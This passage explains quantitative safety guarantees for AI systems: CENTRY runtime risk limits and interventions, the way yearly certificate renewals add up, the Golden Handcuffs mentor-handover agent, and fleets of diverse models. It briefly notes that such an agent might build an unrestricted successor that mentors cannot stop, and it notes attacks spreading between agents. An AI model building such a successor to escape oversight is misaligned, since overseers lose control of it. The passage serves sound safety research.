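The actual risk levels are hidden, so CENTRY estimates these probabilities from the system's behaviour. The guarantee assumes that an estimate is never too low by more than a known margin ε, and requires every estimate to be at most δ/(3T) − ε. In the example, no intervention can meet this requirement unless ε is at most one in 300,000. By the rule of three, showing that a rate is below one in 300,000 takes about 900,000 clean trials, so it would be very difficult to confirm such a small margin by testing.

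When a component's estimated risk rises above its limit, CENTRY cuts off a dataset, reduces computing power, disables tools, switches to a safer model or requires human approval. In an invented example, an assistant for doctors gives a confident answer about combining two drugs without citing a source. CENTRY rates the dataset risk at 0.977, above the limit of 0.3, so it disables an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant answers confidently. The model predicts that the rating will fall to 0.02.

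CENTRY's bound on the expected delay of these interventions adds the time to detect a problem to the time to bring it under control. The control time depends on the square of the excess over the limit, which is (0.977 − 0.3)² ≈ 0.46 in the example. If the interventions remove an average of 10% of this quantity per step and the operator accepts a remainder of 0.01, this part of the bound is about 460 steps. A steady decline of 10% per step would reach 0.01 in 37 steps, so the bound may be very cautious.

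CENTRY's limits apply to the rate of expected harm, so they do not cap the total. If a component's limit is one expected harm per million steps, a system can stay within it forever and still cause one harm per million steps on average. An operator who wants to limit the lifetime total therefore also needs to track how much of that allowance remains. CENTRY's developers have not yet tested it on a large AI system, and its guarantee requires that effective interventions are always available.

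### Renewing a certificate

Many operators would probably prefer to certify a fleet for one year and renew the certificate each year. If each certificate limits that year's risk to 1%, given no earlier harm, the probability of any harm within 30 years can still be as high as 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. CENTRY's guarantee also adds up across periods, so ten consecutive periods with δ = 1% allow a total of up to 10%.

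A regulator who renews a fleet's approval whenever the coming year adds a risk of at most 1% accepts a risk of up to 26% over 30 years, and more over longer periods, even though the 1% bound still holds for the next year after 29 harmless ones. To keep the lifetime total at 1%, the regulator would have to deduct each year's bound from a single balance, even if the year was harmless, or shrink the yearly limits on a schedule.

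Renewal still lets developers correct the world model, and a better proof may justify a tighter bound for the next year. The risk that a reused world model is wrong still counts only once, but each new version of the AI system adds its own one-off risk.

Repeated applications also give an unsafe system more chances to pass. If an audit wrongly approves an unsafe system 5% of the time and its errors are independent, a developer who submits ten unsafe versions has a 40% chance of getting at least one approved.

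### The Golden Handcuffs guarantee

A different approach is to design an agent that is never the first to cause certain harms. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a theoretical agent that learns to earn rewards but sometimes hands control to a trusted mentor, either a human or another AI system.

The actual rewards are between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes they could be as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it believes that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected future reward, scaled to a per-step average, falls to −1 or below.

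The guarantee covers any event that a computer program can recognise from the record of the agent's actions and observations. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own reward-seeking policy never causes the event before a mentor has done so. This holds without any time limit, so no small per-step probability adds up over time.

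The proof uses the agent's initial beliefs, which give some weight to every computable theory of the world. One theory agrees with everything the agent has seen but predicts a reward of −L forever once the event occurs, so no data from before the event can count against it. Its weight is about 2⁻ᴷ, ignoring the constant. For an event with K = 20, that is about one in a million, so an L of about two million would bring the expected reward below −1. Each additional bit of K doubles the required L.

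If a mentor causes the event, the agent may eventually cause it too. But if L is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors would have to cause at least the first 36 occurrences.

The risk from the mentors themselves can still accumulate because the number of handovers keeps growing, even though the share of time under mentor control approaches zero. To explore, the agent hands control to a mentor with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, unless a mentor is already in control. That gives up to about 15,000 handovers in the first million steps and 1.5 million in the first billion. If each carries a one-in-a-million risk that the mentor causes a catastrophe, the sum of the risks can reach 1.5% after a million steps and 150% after a billion.

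The agent also hands over control when it expects low rewards. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of such steps is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step and w is the initial weight of the true theory. With L at two million, γ = 0.99 and a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 14 billion steps. The actual number may be far smaller, but the result does not rule out that strong protection would require an enormous amount of help.

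No computer can run this exact agent, because its calculations cover all computable theories. The guarantee also does not cover harms that are too complex to describe with a short program, and it blocks beneficial new actions along with dangerous ones. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

### Running different models side by side

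An operator can reduce the risk of simultaneous failure by using several models. Suppose each model has a 0.1% chance of a flaw that makes all its copies cause harm at once. The table compares a million copies of one model with 100,000 copies of each of ten models, assuming the models' flaws are independent.

| | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one flaw | 0.1% | 1.0% |
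| Expected number of harms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a million harms | 0.1% | practically zero |

Using ten models is safer than using one if society can cope with 100,000 harms but not with a million. If a single flawed model is enough for a catastrophe, using ten is ten times as dangerous. The flaws are unlikely to be fully independent, because models from different developers often fail on the same inputs. If a tenth of each model's risk comes from a flaw that all ten share, the chance of a million harms is one in 10,000, only ten times lower than with one model.

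Running different models in a fleet can also slow an attack that spreads between agents. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, if each compromised agent compromises two others on average, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of a fleet whose agents are connected at random. If the attack works on only one of ten equally common models, the average falls to 0.2 and the outbreak soon dies out. Dividing the fleet into ten isolated groups instead would limit an outbreak to about 8% of the fleet, unless the attacker starts in several groups.

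The drawback is that developers have to prove and maintain ten certificates. Testing need not take ten times as many trials if each model's share of the work stays fixed, because testers can draw one pooled sample from the whole fleet. But a pooled sample only bounds the average risk. A model that does a tenth of the work could have a risk up to ten times that bound, so the operator could not safely give it all the work. With a separate certificate for each model, the operator can withdraw a faulty model and let the others take over, which makes it less disruptive to stop a model at the first sign of trouble.
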